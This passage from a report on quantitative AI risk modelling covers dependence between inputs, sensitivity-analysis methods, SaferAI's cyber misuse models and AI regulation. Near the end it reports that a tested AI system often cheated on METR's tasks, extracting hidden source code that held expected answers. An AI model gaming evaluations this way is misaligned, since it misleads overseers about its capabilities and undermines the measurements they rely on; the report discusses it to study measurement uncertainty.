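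Bates accepted much of this. He hadn't let respondents give distributions, although some told him that their views had two peaks. He also thought the weakest part of his argument was treating a survey of this community as a reliable distribution of the risk. He maintained that any set of estimates would produce the same lopsided pattern if some of them were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. He is right about the pattern, but the size of the gap between mean and median still depends on the spread of the answers, which in this survey mostly reflects who replied.

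### When pessimists are pessimistic about everything

The third objection, which Bates called the strongest, is that his method draws each step independently, although a person who gives a high answer to one question may give high answers to all of them. If one respondent answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%, their individual totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If their answers are instead mixed step by step, each step has a mean of 54.5%, and the mean of the product is only 2.6%.

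Bates looked for such patterns and found more correlation between the answers than chance would produce, mainly involving the alignment step. He argued that merging the steps had a similar effect to correlation and had not changed his conclusion. Another reader proposed a more direct test by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the mixed forecasts. Using respondents' own answers raised the mean from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%, though some of the difference may come from missing answers.

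Bates judged the effect too large to ignore but too small to invalidate his approach. For expected harm, the effect is large because it nearly doubles the estimate, to 17.3%, which is above the Future Fund's 15%. That figure isn't necessarily correct. People may be consistently pessimistic because they expect very capable AI, which would make several steps more likely, or simply by temperament. But independence is also an assumption, and these data are some evidence against it.

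### How much dependence changes the answer

Dependence can mean two things in a chain of steps. First, success at one step can affect the chance of success at the next. The example model accounts for this with conditional probabilities. Second, the analyst's errors about the rates may be related. If attackers are more skilled than the analyst thinks, the estimates for execution, privilege escalation and collection may all be too low, even though each is conditional on the step before.

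The mean of the product of two inputs equals the product of their means plus their covariance, which measures how far they move together. That is why the mean product of three flat inputs rises from 1/8 when they are independent to 1/4 when they always share the same value *p*, since 1/4 is the average of *p*³ between 0 and 1. In the example model, sharing the same value doubles the expected yearly harm from $125 million to $250 million.

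The effect is smaller for narrower inputs. With the beta distributions fitted earlier to the expert's ranges for execution and privilege escalation, and collection fixed at 90%, the expected harm is about $307 million if the two rates are independent and about $345 million if they move together perfectly.

For very wide inputs, even a weak correlation can matter more than everything else in the model. Take the three lognormal inputs from the start of this section again:

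| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | Median yearly harm | Mean yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $315 million | $6 billion |
| 0.2 | $315 million | $19 billion |
| 0.5 | $315 million | $113 billion |

The last figure is absurd for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. An analyst who gets such a result should recheck the inputs. There can't be many groups that each make many attempts and also cause huge average losses, because they would run out of suitable victims.

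Dependence can also lower the estimate. When an attacker can try three routes and needs only one to work, the mean chance of success falls from the earlier 87.5% to 75% if all three routes have the same unknown rate, and to 50% if they always succeed or fail together. When an analyst adds up the harm from several scenarios, dependence leaves the mean unchanged but widens the spread. For nine scenarios that each have a standard deviation of $50 million, the standard deviation of the total is $150 million if they are independent and $450 million if they move together perfectly.

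### Shared parents, copulas and sampling by expert

The clearest way to represent dependence is to add its cause to the model. In a Bayesian network, this cause is a shared parent, a node with arrows to several inputs. Suppose attackers are equally likely to have low or high skill:

| Step | Low skill | High skill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | 50% | 90% | 70% |
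| Collection | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| All three | 12.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |

Each step has the same average as in the example model, but the expected yearly harm rises from $315 million to $363 million. The drawback is that experts have to estimate every step once for each level of skill. The number of estimates grows quickly when a step has several parents. A step with three parents, each with two levels, needs eight estimates.

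When the analyst thinks inputs move together but can't name a cause, Murray and colleagues suggest a copula, a function that links several distributions without changing any of them. With the common Gaussian copula, the computer draws a set of correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each number to its percentile, and takes the corresponding input's value at that percentile. For three flat inputs whose rank correlation is *r* for every pair, the mean product is (1 + *r*)/8. A correlation of 0.5 gives 18.75%, halfway between the results for independence and perfect dependence.

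But someone has to supply a correlation for each pair of inputs. Five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45, and few experts could defend 45 correlations. The correlations also have to be compatible. If input A moves closely with B and B moves closely with C, A and C can't move strongly in opposite directions. Even with every correlation fixed, the analyst has to choose the type of copula, which affects how often extreme values coincide.

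SaferAI's method of sampling whole experts needs no extra questions, and it keeps together the answers of an expert who is pessimistic throughout. The test that raised the mean in Bates's survey to 17.3% also sampled whole respondents. The main drawback is that every expert has to estimate every input, including those outside their field. Sampling by expert also captures only differences between experts. If all nine experts underestimate attackers for the same reason, sampling among them won't reveal the error.

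An analyst can calculate the result once with independent inputs and once with inputs that move together perfectly. If both results lead to the same decision, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the correlations. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the correlations between the widest inputs, since covariance depends on the spread of both inputs as well as on their correlation.

### What SaferAI left out

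SaferAI's models capture some of the dependence between inputs by using conditional probabilities and by making several inputs depend on the same benchmark scores. When two routes share a step, the team calculates that step once. Suppose both routes begin with the same break-in, which succeeds half the time, and each route then works 40% of the time. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²), or 32%. Treating the routes as fully independent would give 36%.

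The benchmark score, as a shared parent, explains only part of the dependence between inputs. When Murray and colleagues calculate the risk for one fixed score, as they did for the best AI systems of the time, the score no longer varies, so it can't account for related errors in what experts infer from it. They are also unclear about other shared causes, such as attacker skill. They write that they handle these through common parents, but also that they left these more advanced methods out of their cyber example for simplicity.

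They acknowledge leaving out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. The example model leaves it out too. Suppose the example model has two equally likely cases, one with 50 groups and a 20% success rate and one with 150 groups and a 43% success rate. The averages are still 100 groups and 31.5%, but the expected yearly harm is $372.5 million, 18% more than if the two inputs were independent. AI could strengthen this link by making attacks both easier to start and more likely to succeed, in which case a model without it would understate the uplift.

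The most serious shared cause that Murray and colleagues discuss is a failure to draw out an AI system's full abilities in testing, which would bias the inputs in every scenario at once. They expect that the probability of such a failure, if included explicitly, would influence the results more than any other input.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests missed important abilities. If they did, the three step probabilities are 70%, 85% and 95% instead of 50%, 70% and 90%, and each group makes 15 attempts a year instead of 10. Yearly harm is then $848 million instead of $315 million, and the mean over both cases is about $422 million. An analyst who gave each of the four inputs an independent 20% chance of being too low would get a similar mean, about $395 million, but would put the chance of the $848 million outcome at 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, instead of 20%.

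## Testing how much the result depends on the inputs

A different curve, a different default or a shared cause can each move the example model's result by hundreds of millions of dollars. A sensitivity analysis looks for such effects systematically, by measuring how a result changes when the inputs or their distributions change. A sensible order is:

1. Change one input at a time and hold the others fixed.
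2. Give the most important inputs a differently shaped distribution.
3. Vary all the inputs together and work out how much each contributes to the spread.
4. Change the structure of the model.
5. Check whether any of these changes would alter the decision.

### One input at a time

Suppose four inputs to the example model are uncertain and independent, and each has a lognormal distribution with its usual value as the median. For illustration, the 90% range extends a factor of 10 either side of the median for groups, 5 for harm per success, 3 for attempts and 2 for the overall chance of success (the three steps combined). The last column shows the yearly harm when one input moves across its 90% range and the others stay at their medians.

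| Input | 90% range | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 to 1,000 | $31.5 million to $3.15 billion |
| Harm per success | $0.2 million to $5 million | $63 million to $1.58 billion |
| Attempts per group | 3.3 to 30 | $105 million to $945 million |
| Overall success | 16% to 63% | $158 million to $630 million |

This test takes little effort and shows which inputs to examine first. It can also reveal results that move in the wrong direction. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the language model's estimates sometimes implied a lower risk when the attacker's AI system could solve a harder task. The risk should not have fallen, because the prompt stated that the system could also solve all the easier tasks. The human experts' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty. SaferAI suggests that the language model's estimates may reflect how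 relevant each task was to the attack step, or that the model may have ranked the tasks' difficulty better than the team did.

Changing one input at a time can't show what happens when several are wrong together. If either the number of groups or the number of attempts rises by 30%, yearly harm is about $410 million. If both rise by 30%, it is $532 million. Setting all four inputs to their high values overstates the combined effect. It gives $94.5 billion, while the 95th percentile is about $7 billion in a simulation that draws the inputs independently.

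### Another shape over the same range

The next test keeps an input's range but changes the shape of its distribution, without adding any evidence about criminals. If the number of groups has a flat distribution from 10 to 1,000 instead of the lognormal, its mean rises from about 266 to 505. Expected yearly harm rises by about 90%, from $1.85 billion to $3.5 billion, and the chance that harm exceeds $500 million rises from 40% to 73%.

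The widest input is a sensible place to start, because the shape of the distribution matters less for a narrow input. Giving overall success a flat distribution over its 90% range raises expected harm by only about 14%.

### Varying everything together

How an analyst varies the inputs can determine the result of the test. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 1991) tested Pathfinder, an early AI system that diagnosed 63 diseases of the lymph system. With probabilities supplied by a medical expert, Pathfinder got 59 of 60 known cases right. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to all the probabilities that linked diseases to symptoms reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%, so the system looked fragile.

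But a change of 5 points is small for a probability of 50% and very large for one of 1%. In a follow-up, the researchers added the noise to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps changes small near 0 and 100%. They left probabilities of exactly 0 or 100% unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on that scale, or about 6 points for a probability of 50%, accuracy was still 90%, and they concluded that Pathfinder was robust after all.

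Their follow-up is the better test of a diagnostic system, where a probability of 0 or 100% often follows from a definition. But in a risk model, a probability of 100% may be the entry that most needs testing. For example, everyone involved in the hacking tests described earlier wrongly believed that the tests were isolated from the internet.

### Sobol indices

Once all the inputs vary, the analyst needs a way to divide the spread among them. Sobol indices divide up the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. To calculate the first-order index for the number of groups:

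1. Fix the number of groups at one value, draw the other inputs many times and record the average result.
2. Repeat this for many values of the number of groups, drawn from its distribution.
3. Divide the variance of these averages by the variance of the full simulation.

The first-order index for the number of groups is the share of the variance that we could expect to remove by learning that number exactly. It leaves out interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input. With *k* inputs there are 2^*k* − 1 separate effects and interactions, or 1,023 for ten inputs. Analysts therefore usually report only these two indices for each input, as *Influence of passenger head-position uncertainty on infection risk predictions* (2026) explains.

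In the example model, the logarithm of yearly harm is the sum of the logarithms of the four inputs, so it has no interactions. Each input's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its factor. For groups that is (ln 10)², or 5.30, and for the other three it is 2.59, 1.21 and 0.48. The total is 9.58, so groups account for 55%. The picture changes if we measure harm in dollars:

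| Input | Share of variance of log harm | First-order index, harm in dollars | Total index, harm in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 55% | 18% | 88% |
| Harm per success | 27% | 5% | 63% |
| Attempts per group | 13% | 2% | 37% |
| Overall success | 5% | 1% | 17% |

When the output is measured in dollars, the first-order indices add up to only about a quarter, because most of the variance comes from rare draws in which several inputs are high at once. Reporting only the 18% would make the number of groups look unimportant. The logarithmic version is easier to use for questions such as "which input could make us wrong by a factor of ten?"

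The shares also depend on the shape of each distribution. With the flat distribution for the number of groups, that input's share of the variance of log harm falls from 55% to 33%, and harm per success becomes the largest contributor at 40%. The share falls because the flat distribution puts little weight on the lowest numbers of groups, which makes it narrower on a log scale even though its mean is higher.

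Correlated inputs can also distort sensitivity indices that assume independence. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI, reports a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for the same metric. With independent inputs, the first-order index cannot exceed the total index, because the total includes it. The metric had a correlation of −0.30 with another metric, but the calculation treated the two as independent.

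### Borgonovo's delta

Two distributions can have the same variance and very different tails, so a method based on variance can miss an input that mainly affects the chance of a disaster. Emanuele Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions. The analyst fixes one input at a value, recalculates the probability density of the result, and measures the area between the new curve and the original. Delta is half of that area, averaged over the input's possible values. It is 0 if the input has no effect on the result and approaches 1 if the result depends on it almost completely.

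In the example model, delta is about 0.33 for groups, 0.19 for harm per success, 0.12 for attempts and 0.07 for overall success. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that delta doesn't change under transformations such as taking logarithms, so these values are the same whether we measure harm in dollars or in log dollars. Delta also works with dependent inputs, which is one reason *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) preferred it.

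However, deltas don't generally add up to 1, so we can't read 0.33 as a third of the uncertainty. Delta also doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk, or whether it affects the middle of the distribution or the tail. Estimating delta takes many model runs, and *Bayesian inference of numerical modeling-based morphodynamics* (2025) warns that it can become unsuitable when each run takes a lot of computation or there are many inputs. This is rarely a problem for a model that only multiplies a few numbers.

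### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To divide variance among inputs, the analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, records how much more variance each one explains, and averages these amounts over every possible order. The averages are called Shapley effects. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that, for independent inputs, each effect equals the input's own Sobol index plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of.

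For harm in dollars, the Shapley effects in the example model are about 49% for groups, 30% for harm per success, 15% for attempts and 7% for overall success. They add up to 100%, apart from rounding, while the total Sobol indices add up to more than 200% because they count each interaction once for every input involved. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) cites this repeated counting as a reason to prefer Shapley effects, even when the inputs are independent.

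Shapley effects also stay positive and add up to 100% when inputs are correlated, while Sobol indices stop being shares of the variance, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). But correlation can give a positive Shapley effect to an input that has no influence on the result. If an irrelevant quantity rises and falls exactly with the number of groups, the two share the effect equally, although changing only the irrelevant one wouldn't change the result. The number of possible orders of the inputs also grows quickly, from 24 for four inputs to 3.6 million for ten, so models with many inputs need approximations.

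### What SaferAI found in its nine cyber models

SaferAI applied two of these methods to its nine cyber models at three levels of AI capability: no AI, the best systems of October 2025, and a system that can solve every task in the two benchmarks. In almost every model, the variance of total risk grew and its distribution became flatter as capability rose.

Some of that growth could reflect higher estimates. If AI triples every value of yearly harm, the variance becomes nine times larger, even though the analyst is no less sure in relative terms. The team's other comparison removes this effect by rescaling each distribution to the same median and the same width of its middle half. For the one scenario that human experts estimated, the tails still became heavier with each level of capability. The experts were therefore less certain about stronger AI, which is reasonable, since nobody had observed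 a system at the highest level.

The language model's estimates for the same scenario showed no such trend. Their rescaled spread was similar at all three levels and smallest for 2025 systems. Because the language model supplied the AI estimates for the other eight scenarios, those scenarios are weaker evidence that uncertainty grows with capability.

SaferAI used Borgonovo's delta to measure how much each of four factors contributed to the uncertainty in its estimate of total risk: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per attack. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, so better data on just one of them wouldn't settle the total. The team also took this as a sign that all four contribute similarly, but the finding doesn't show that by itself. In the example model, no input has a delta near 1 either, yet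 the delta for groups is more than four times the delta for overall success.

SaferAI used Shapley attribution for a different purpose, to measure how much each factor contributes to the difference in expected harm with and without AI. Since the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of the ratio between its values with and without AI. Suppose AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts by 50% and overall success by 20%, but lowers the harm per success by 10%. Yearly harm in the example model rises from $315 million to $612 million. SaferAI scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%, which gives 46% for attempts, 21% each for groups and success, and −12% for harm per success.

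Across the nine scenarios, none of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase. The same factor could be crucial in one scenario and have little or even a negative effect in another. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, and the language model's stated reasons included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. Among the attack steps, five tended to matter more than the rest:

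- initial access, or getting into the victim's system
- execution
- privilege escalation
- lateral movement, or spreading to other machines
- impact, or doing the final damage

This pattern wasn't consistent either, and initial access had a negative share in some scenarios.

These shares don't show how large the increase is. If every logarithm in the example above were a tenth as large, yearly harm would rise by only 7%, but the shares would be the same. The shares also don't measure uncertainty, because an input can cause most of the uplift even if we know its value precisely. Some of the negative shares may come from the language model's narrow ranges, which lower the mean of a skewed input, as in the previous section.

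### Changing the model's structure

All the tests so far use the same formula. The following table uses the example model's most likely values and changes only the structure. The changes are invented, but each describes something that could plausibly happen.

| Change | Yearly harm |
|---|---|
| None | $315 million |
| Groups that fail at execution get one more independent try | $472.5 million |
| Attacks need a further step, which succeeds 60% of the time | $189 million |
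| After 200 successes, firms improve their defences and halve the success rate | $257.5 million |

SaferAI lists several structural simplifications in its models: defences stay the same as AI improves, each attack step either succeeds or fails completely, and attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities. The team says it could relax the last assumption by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets such access. In the earlier example, where AI raised attempts from 10 to 15 per group, the uplift would fall from $157.5 million to $78.75 million if only half of the groups could get past the safeguards.

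A 2023 interactive model of AI existential risk is an early example of testing both the inputs and a question about structure. It used Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument, which Bates also adapted for his survey. Users could adjust each step with a slider, switch between the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, and choose how much weight to give broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology.

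The modellers also tested how the result changed as they assumed more uncertainty around Carlsmith's estimates. With no uncertainty, the probability of catastrophe was 5%. As uncertainty increased, the median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. The small drop in the mean came from the modellers' choice to keep each input's median fixed instead of its mean.

They then pointed out that the fall in the median depends on the model's structure. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six things to happen. If survival instead required people to solve six problems, widening the uncertainty would lower the median chance of survival and make the danger look greater. They rightly called the apparent fall in risk an illusion, since a decision about expected harm depends on the mean. They also thought analysts should be uncertain about which structure is right, but they had built only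 Carlsmith's version. Users could therefore change any probability in the model but could not test a different structure.

### Does the decision change?

How much a change in the result matters depends more on whether it would change a decision than on its size. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly harm of up to $500 million. The example model gave $125 million with flat defaults for the three steps, $315 million with the most likely values and $769.5 million with the upper limits from the interval calculation. The first two figures are acceptable and the third is not, so a report that gave only the $315 million figure would omit the fact that the regulator's decision depends on which inputs are used.

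The same distribution can pass or fail the regulator's limit depending on which summary figure is used. With the four lognormal inputs, the median yearly harm is $315 million, the mean is $1.85 billion and the chance of exceeding the limit is 40%. The regulator has to specify which figure it will use before anyone runs the model, because otherwise a developer can choose one that passes.

The analyst can also calculate how far each input would have to move to change the conclusion. With the other inputs at their usual values, yearly harm passes $500 million if there are more than about 159 groups, if each group makes more than about 16 attempts, if more than half of attempts succeed, or if the average loss exceeds about $1.6 million. An expert who can't describe a whole distribution for the number of groups may still be able to judge whether there could plausibly be more than 159.

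A verdict is especially sensitive to its inputs when the claim depends on many parts and the standard is high. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This part had seven components, all of them necessary, so a reviewer needed to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. At 99% each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 93%. The verdict can therefore depend on a difference of 0.3 percentage points in each component, which few experts could reliably judge.

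Sobol indices also work for a yes-or-no result. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating without more computing hardware or human researchers. In his model, this requires two rates of return to be above 1, one for capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and one for efficiency (the amount of research that AI produces with a given amount of computing). His central estimates, 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, meet both conditions.

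He then drew six inputs from their distributions 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, and the median of the lower return was 0.99, just below the threshold. The answer therefore changes from "yes" with the central estimates to "no" with this median, although Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 1.07 and 0.99.

According to the indices, learning the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. Both conditions held in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. This is a strong reason to measure efficiency progress better, especially since published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

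Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. The 45% also depends on those distributions, and would be lower if he had given efficiency progress a narrower range. His model leaves out limits on the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the indices don't measure how much those limits matter.

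The same calculation for the example model and the $500 million limit gives 37% for groups, 17% for harm per success, 8% for attempts and 3% for overall success. The remaining 35% comes from interactions.

### Ranges that leave out a known doubt

A sensitivity analysis reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst has put into it. If an overconfident expert gives the number of groups a range of a factor of 2 either way instead of a factor of 10, that input's share of the variance of log harm falls from 55% to 10%. The input then looks like a poor target for research because the expert was too sure about it. This is a particular concern when language models provide the estimates, because their ranges were less consistent than those of human experts in SaferAI's study.

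A range can also be too narrow because it assumes one way of measuring. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a system completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating:

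| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An analyst who sampled from the 95% interval around the usual figure would never draw 71 or 270 hours, because the interval covers statistical error under one scoring rule but not uncertainty about which rule to use. Running the risk model once under each rule is a better test. Averaging the three figures would make little sense, because they measure different things. A criminal may not care whether an AI system solves a task by an approved method, but an exploit that works only against a test's scoring software is useless in a real attack.

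The choice can matter a lot in a model that uses time horizons. Under Tadepalli's central estimate, time horizons double about every 131 days, so the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours corresponds to almost a year of progress, and the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours to about 20 months. In his model, the growth of time horizons had a first-order index of 0.00, but he took its range from the statistical interval for the trend, which didn't include this kind of uncertainty.

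METR considered none of its three results robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the system wasn't far beyond its competitors. A decision can therefore be stable even when an input isn't, if separate evidence supports it.

### When a stable result is wrong

Decision analysts have long observed that small or even moderate changes to the inputs rarely change the best choice in a well-designed model. Ng and Abramson found the same for Pathfinder's diagnoses in their follow-up. They could also check those diagnoses against 60 cases with known answers. Most AI risk models have no such cases, so a stable result shows only that the inputs the analyst varied don't matter much over the ranges tested.

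If the example model omits a step that only one attack in ten gets through, every result is ten times too high. Each input's share of the variance is still the same as in the corrected model, because dividing every draw by ten doesn't change the relative spread. The deltas, the Shapley effects and the ranking of the inputs don't change either. To find the error, the analyst needs evidence from outside the model, such as a count of successful attacks. If investigators who can detect nearly every success find about 30 a year instead of 315, something is missing from the formula.

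## Deciding whether sensitivity analyses should be required

A sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion depends on one convenient assumption, which a regulator who has to act on a developer's estimate would want to know. It can't reveal a step that the model omits. Current AI rules call for developers to assess risk and sometimes to discuss uncertainty, but the ones described below don't explicitly call for a sensitivity analysis.

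### What the AI rules ask for

The European Union's rules are the most detailed. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet this requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers, such as recalling a model, start on 2 August 2026.

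Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to model each systemic risk, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". Neither measure mentions sensitivity analysis.

Uncertainty does appear elsewhere in the Code:

- A company has to forecast when its models will reach the next risk tier, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the forecast.
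- When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it has to add a safety margin. The margin should allow for later gains in capability, for flaws in the assessment and for safeguards that fail.
- Its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has to explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.
- The same report has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for safety would no longer hold.

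The last of these comes closest to a sensitivity analysis. For the example model and a limit of $500 million, a company could answer it well by stating that yearly harm becomes unacceptable above about 159 groups or 16 attempts per group. But the Code doesn't require numbers, so the company could also write that harm becomes unacceptable "if capabilities improve substantially".

The safety margin has a similar weakness. METR's published template, which companies can adapt for the Code, refers to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" without specifying their size. A company can't tell whether a margin of 20% is enough until it knows how much its result could change.

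The Code may already require sensitivity analysis indirectly, because both measures call for methods that are at least "state of the art", and engineers have used such analysis for decades. However, Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, so a company could dispute this reading. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply. Short guidance could settle the point without a new law.

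California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), says that large developers must publish a framework for managing risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The state can fine companies that don't comply. The summary mentions neither uncertainty nor sensitivity analysis.

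An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol, which is different from checking its risk estimates. The summary of the final law doesn't include this requirement. According to the legislature's findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law is meant to create more transparency.

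Jackson and colleagues summarise SB 53 as defining a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition quantifies the harm but uses "plausibly" instead of a probability, so a company can apply it without any input distributions. Jackson and colleagues describe New York's RAISE Act as requiring safety frameworks for severe harms and reports of critical safety incidents. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, which Mondaq published in April 2026.

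### What developers and researchers publish

A sensitivity analysis requires a risk estimate, and few are public. Touzet and colleagues noted in 2025 that most published attempts to estimate risk go no further than capability scores.

Company frameworks mostly state their thresholds in words rather than numbers. In their study of cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues quote a partial exception from Magic, which develops AI for programming. One of its thresholds is a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another is that a malicious person with a talented computer science undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking such infrastructure. The second threshold gives exact figures for time and money but not for the probability, which is the hardest part to estimate.

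Academic work on AI has similar gaps, even where uncertainty would be easy to report. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring software. It found that the studies gave no estimate of variability for 75% of their results, and that only one of 21 common fairness measures could express uncertainty as a probability.

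The team shows why this matters with a US rule of thumb that treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose a hiring tool's ratio averages 85%, which seems to pass. In their illustration, widening the spread around that average makes an unfair outcome over 60% more likely. If the average is 75%, a wider spread makes an unfair outcome less likely, because more results exceed 80% by chance. These studies concern hiring rather than catastrophic risk, but they suggest that many authors won't report uncertainty unless someone asks them to.

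### Fields that already ask for it

Several older fields have written the request down:

| Guidance | Who follows it | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG-1855 (revised 2017) | Nuclear operators who support a request with a risk model | Find the assumptions that could move the result across an acceptance guideline, and test them | Guidance; operators may propose another method |
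| US Environmental Protection Agency, Monte Carlo principles and policy (1997) | Authors of Monte Carlo assessments for the agency | Describe the input distributions, present sensitivity analyses and account for strong correlations | Agency policy, not a regulation |
| US Office of Management and Budget, Circular A-4 (2003) | Federal agencies that propose major rules | Give results at two discount rates, 3% and 7%; add a formal uncertainty analysis if yearly effects reach $1 billion | Instruction to agencies |
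| European Food Safety Authority, uncertainty guidance (2018) | The authority's own scientists and panels | Identify uncertainties and state their combined effect, in numbers where possible | Applies to all its scientific assessments |
| US Federal Reserve and Comptroller of the Currency, model-risk guidance (2011) | Banks | Use sensitivity analysis where it suits the model; have people who didn't build the model check it | Supervisory guidance, not law |

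A 2023 revision of Circular A-4 replaced the 2003 version for a time, but a January 2025 executive order required the budget office to reinstate the older one.

All five requests are in guidance rather than statute. Guidance is easier to revise, which would be an advantage for AI. Two of the five also show how to keep the work proportionate. The nuclear guidance focuses on assumptions that could change a decision, and Circular A-4 reserves its most demanding analysis for the most expensive rules.

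It is harder to show that such requests make anyone safer. Touzet and colleagues think risk modelling helped make nuclear power and aviation much safer. But those industries also improved their equipment, training and incident reporting, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from modelling, let alone from sensitivity analysis.

Banking provides more direct evidence. Regulators let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had banks assess the same hypothetical borrowers. Differences between their models could move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks systematically understated risk in these models, even though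 supervisors had to approve the models first. Banks with more to gain understated it more. This supports the worry that companies choose favourable inputs, and it suggests that rules about model quality don't stop them when only the company can see what it chose.

### What 22 experts said about checking AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues discussed these problems at a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and published the results in 2026. The paper reports themes and suggestions but not how many participants supported each one. Several of its authors build AI risk models, so the paper is better evidence of what modellers consider feasible than of what regulators should require.

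Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but models of catastrophic AI risk have no such outcomes to be checked against. The workshop therefore considered two tests that don't need past outcomes. One is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much each input affects the result, since an error matters less in an input that hardly affects it. The other checks whether Shapley attribution ranks the inputs in the same order when different experts supply the numbers.

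According to the paper, a model can pass both checks and still misrepresent the real risk, so the checks are better for rejecting weak estimates than for certifying that an estimate is strong. If the ranking of the inputs changes completely with each new group of experts, nobody should use the model to decide which input to study next.

The experts also thought that different decisions need different evidence. Enforcing a limit may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while a rougher estimate may be enough to rank safeguards. Suppose one version of the example model puts yearly harm at $315 million, and another, with six times as many groups, puts it at $1.89 billion. Safeguard A halves the number of attempts and safeguard B cuts successful collection by a fifth:

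| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $315 million | $1.89 billion |
| With A | $157.5 million | $945 million |
| With B | $252 million | $1.51 billion |

Both versions favour A, so a developer choosing between two equally expensive safeguards doesn't need to know which version is right. A regulator with a limit of $500 million does need to know, because the estimated risk is within the limit without any safeguard in the first version and above it with either safeguard in the second. The developer also needs the absolute figures if A costs much more than B.

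Workshop participants pointed out that many current models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be lower bounds. If three scenarios already add up to $600 million, the total exceeds the limit whatever the other scenarios contribute. But if they add up to $400 million, the regulator can't conclude that the total is acceptable, however thoroughly those three scenarios are tested.

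### The case for a requirement

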